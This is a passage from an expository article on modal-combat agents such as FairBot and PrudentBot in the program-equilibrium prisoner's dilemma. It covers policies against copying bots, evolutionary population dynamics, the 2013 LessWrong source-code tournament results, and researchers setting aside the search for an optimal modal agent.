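Barasz and colleagues judge informally which opponents are likely, and call PrudentBot "good enough" among the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some opponents will surely ignore predictions of what others do, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, and some will respond to such predictions sensibly, as FairBot and PrudentBot do. They don't expect a JustBot or a TrollBot to arise naturally.

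They would like to formalize this reasoning, but they told a commenter that they had worked on the problem for a while without finding anything satisfactory. Another commenter doubts that mathematics can settle it. He argues that many people consider certain ways of playing unfair for more or less arbitrary reasons, so unfamiliar agents might also punish a strategy for no apparent reason. How often they do so is an empirical question.

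The pseudo tit-for-tat bots, each of which copies the agent's move against the previous bot, are a harder case than TrollBot because copying an opponent's behaviour is fairly natural. LaVictoire proposed defecting against them all unless copying bots were more common than CooperateBots. With the payoffs used here, this is exactly the right threshold for choosing between PrudentBot and FairBot, since PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot against bot 0, which is CooperateBot, and one point less against each later bot.

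But an agent can treat the copying bots differently from one another. If it cooperates with bot N, it loses 1 point in that match and gains 2 points against bot N + 1. Cooperating therefore raises its total score whenever bot N + 1 is more than half as common as bot N. The table compares five policies, including two that commenters proposed, against one each of bots 0 to 5.

| Policy | Bot 0 | Bot 1 | Bot 2 | Bot 3 | Bot 4 | Bot 5 | Total |
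|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect, as PrudentBot does** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Cooperate with odd-numbered bots (proposed)** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| **Defect only against bot 0 (proposed)** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| **Always cooperate, as FairBot does** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| **Defect only against bot 5** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

Both of the commenters' policies are exploitable because they cooperate with bot 1 after giving it a reason to defect. An unexploitable agent that defects against one bot must defect against all the later ones. It can choose only where to start defecting, and the best starting point depends on which bots are common.

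In the discussion under LaVictoire's announcement, the commenter who invented these bots also considers a game in which one player submits a bot from the series and the other submits any program. He says that in some equilibria, both players always cooperate. For example, the first player can choose bot 0 with probability 1/2, bot 1 with probability 1/4, bot 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. What the second player gains by defecting against any one bot then exactly equals what it loses against the next, so it has no reason to stop cooperating. This only works if the series is endless, because the second player would defect against a last bot.

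### Populations

Another proposal in the same discussion is to rank agents by how well they do in an evolving population. Agents play each other repeatedly, and the types that score higher become more common. The commenter who suggests this expects TrollBots to nearly disappear from almost any diverse population, and PrudentBots to do better than FairBots if CooperateBots are present.

The payoffs support his claim for simple populations. In a mix of CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and TrollBots, a TrollBot earns as much as a FairBot against every type except FairBot, against which it gets 1 and a FairBot gets 2. The number of TrollBots therefore keeps falling relative to the number of FairBots. PrudentBots increase relative to FairBots as long as there are CooperateBots to exploit.

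Another commenter objects that a population of PrudentBots won't stay that way:

1. When everybody is a PrudentBot, everybody gets 2. FairBots get 2 as well, so they can spread by chance.
2. Once FairBots have replaced the PrudentBots, CooperateBots also get 2 and can spread by chance.
3. Once more than half the population are CooperateBots, a DefectBot averages more than 2, and defectors multiply.

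He concludes that the population will most likely end up as all defectors.

A population of PrudentBots drifts to CooperateBots less easily than this suggests, because a CooperateBot gets 0 from every remaining PrudentBot, which gets 3 in return. A steady trickle of CooperateBots therefore helps PrudentBots resist being replaced by FairBots. But the commenter adds that PrudentBot doesn't punish most kinds of exploitable agent, and JustBot is an example. JustBots get 2 from PrudentBots and from each other, so they too can spread by chance. Once they make up more than half the population, the program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text averages more than 2 by exploiting them.

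The last step of the objection is weaker. DefectBots prosper only while there are CooperateBots to exploit. In a population of 20% FairBots and 80% DefectBots, the FairBots average 1.2 and the DefectBots 1, so the FairBots recover. Even if FairBots died out, new ones could appear and spread by chance, because a lone FairBot earns as much as the DefectBots around it. The population may therefore cycle instead of settling on defection.

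The commenter's own test of stability, much like Critch's stricter definition, requires that any agent that changes ends up worse off. Identical CliqueBots pass this test, but DefectBots don't. He suggests that CliqueBots could recognise each other by a looser comparison than exact text, as long as it still guaranteed that they behaved alike.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong for programs that could read each other's code, and published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played one match against every other entry and had ten seconds to return a move. A program that returned no valid move got the score for cooperating, and its opponent got the score for playing against a defector, so failing to answer was never better than defecting.

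There were 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. A commenter then ran the whole tournament another 100 times to reduce the effect of luck, and the order changed:

| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margaret Sy** | Moved at random, usually defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| **rpglover64** | Moved at random with even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
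| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Moved at random with even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| **selbram** | Simulated its opponent, but never cooperated in the official matches | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Quinn** | Cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| **CooperateBot** | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

The two programs with the highest averages behaved almost like DefectBot. Defection scored well because so many entries cooperated without good reason. A commenter checked the programs that had cooperated with selbram's program and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. Selbram had expected more opponents that simulate, and more mutual cooperation.

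Another commenter thinks the serious entrants prepared for each other and neglected the simple programs that made up most of the field. He expects random programs would do terribly in a second tournament, because they are easy to recognise and defect against. So the scores are another average over one particular mix of opponents.

They also reward finishing ahead, even when that doesn't mean a high payoff. Quinn's nine-second wait was meant to make opponents that ran the program twice exceed their time limit. They would lose a point and Quinn would gain none, so the wait makes sense only if one cares about finishing ahead. A commenter on the paper's announcement makes a similar point about beating PrudentBot. If six copies of a program cooperate with each other but defect against four PrudentBots, and every program plays every other once, each copy scores 14 and each PrudentBot 12. The copies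 finish ahead, but all ten programs would have scored 18 by cooperating.

The tournament provides little evidence about FairBot or PrudentBot. LaVictoire said at the time that he wouldn't enter a program that searched for proofs, because it would always run out of time before finding the ones it needed. He thought a tournament between modal formulas would be feasible, since the outcome of each match can be calculated without searching for proofs.

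### Giving up on a best modal agent

Barasz and colleagues list finding a natural definition of optimality for modal agents as an open problem, as does Arbital's page on modal combat. But a commenter on that page thinks the evidence now "points away from there being any deeply useful form of optimality" for these agents.

The comment's author is probably a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the workshop where the paper began. They say that most of their thinking about decision theory now involves logical inductors, and that modal combat is no longer an essential part of MIRI's research. Researchers introduced logical inductors in 2016, so the comment dates from that year or later.

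A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, often becoming confident of a statement well before anyone proves it. The comment favors this approach because provability logic is more restrictive. A modal agent can act only on what it can prove, but an agent with a logical inductor could act on a well-supported guess, for example that PA is consistent. A logical inductor wouldn't help against TrollBot, which defects against every unexploitable agent however that agent reasons. A comment on *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* likewise calls modal combat "increasingly deprecated" and expresses doubt that Mennen's results are worth developing further.

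Researchers have not agreed on a criterion for ranking such agents. The nearest thing to a shared test is Oesterheld's 2022 question of whether programs designed to cooperate robustly also cooperate with each other. CliqueBot fails because it defects against all four of the other programs he considers. But FairBot and PrudentBot both pass, so the test doesn't rank one above the other, and it only covers partners that researchers happen to have proposed.
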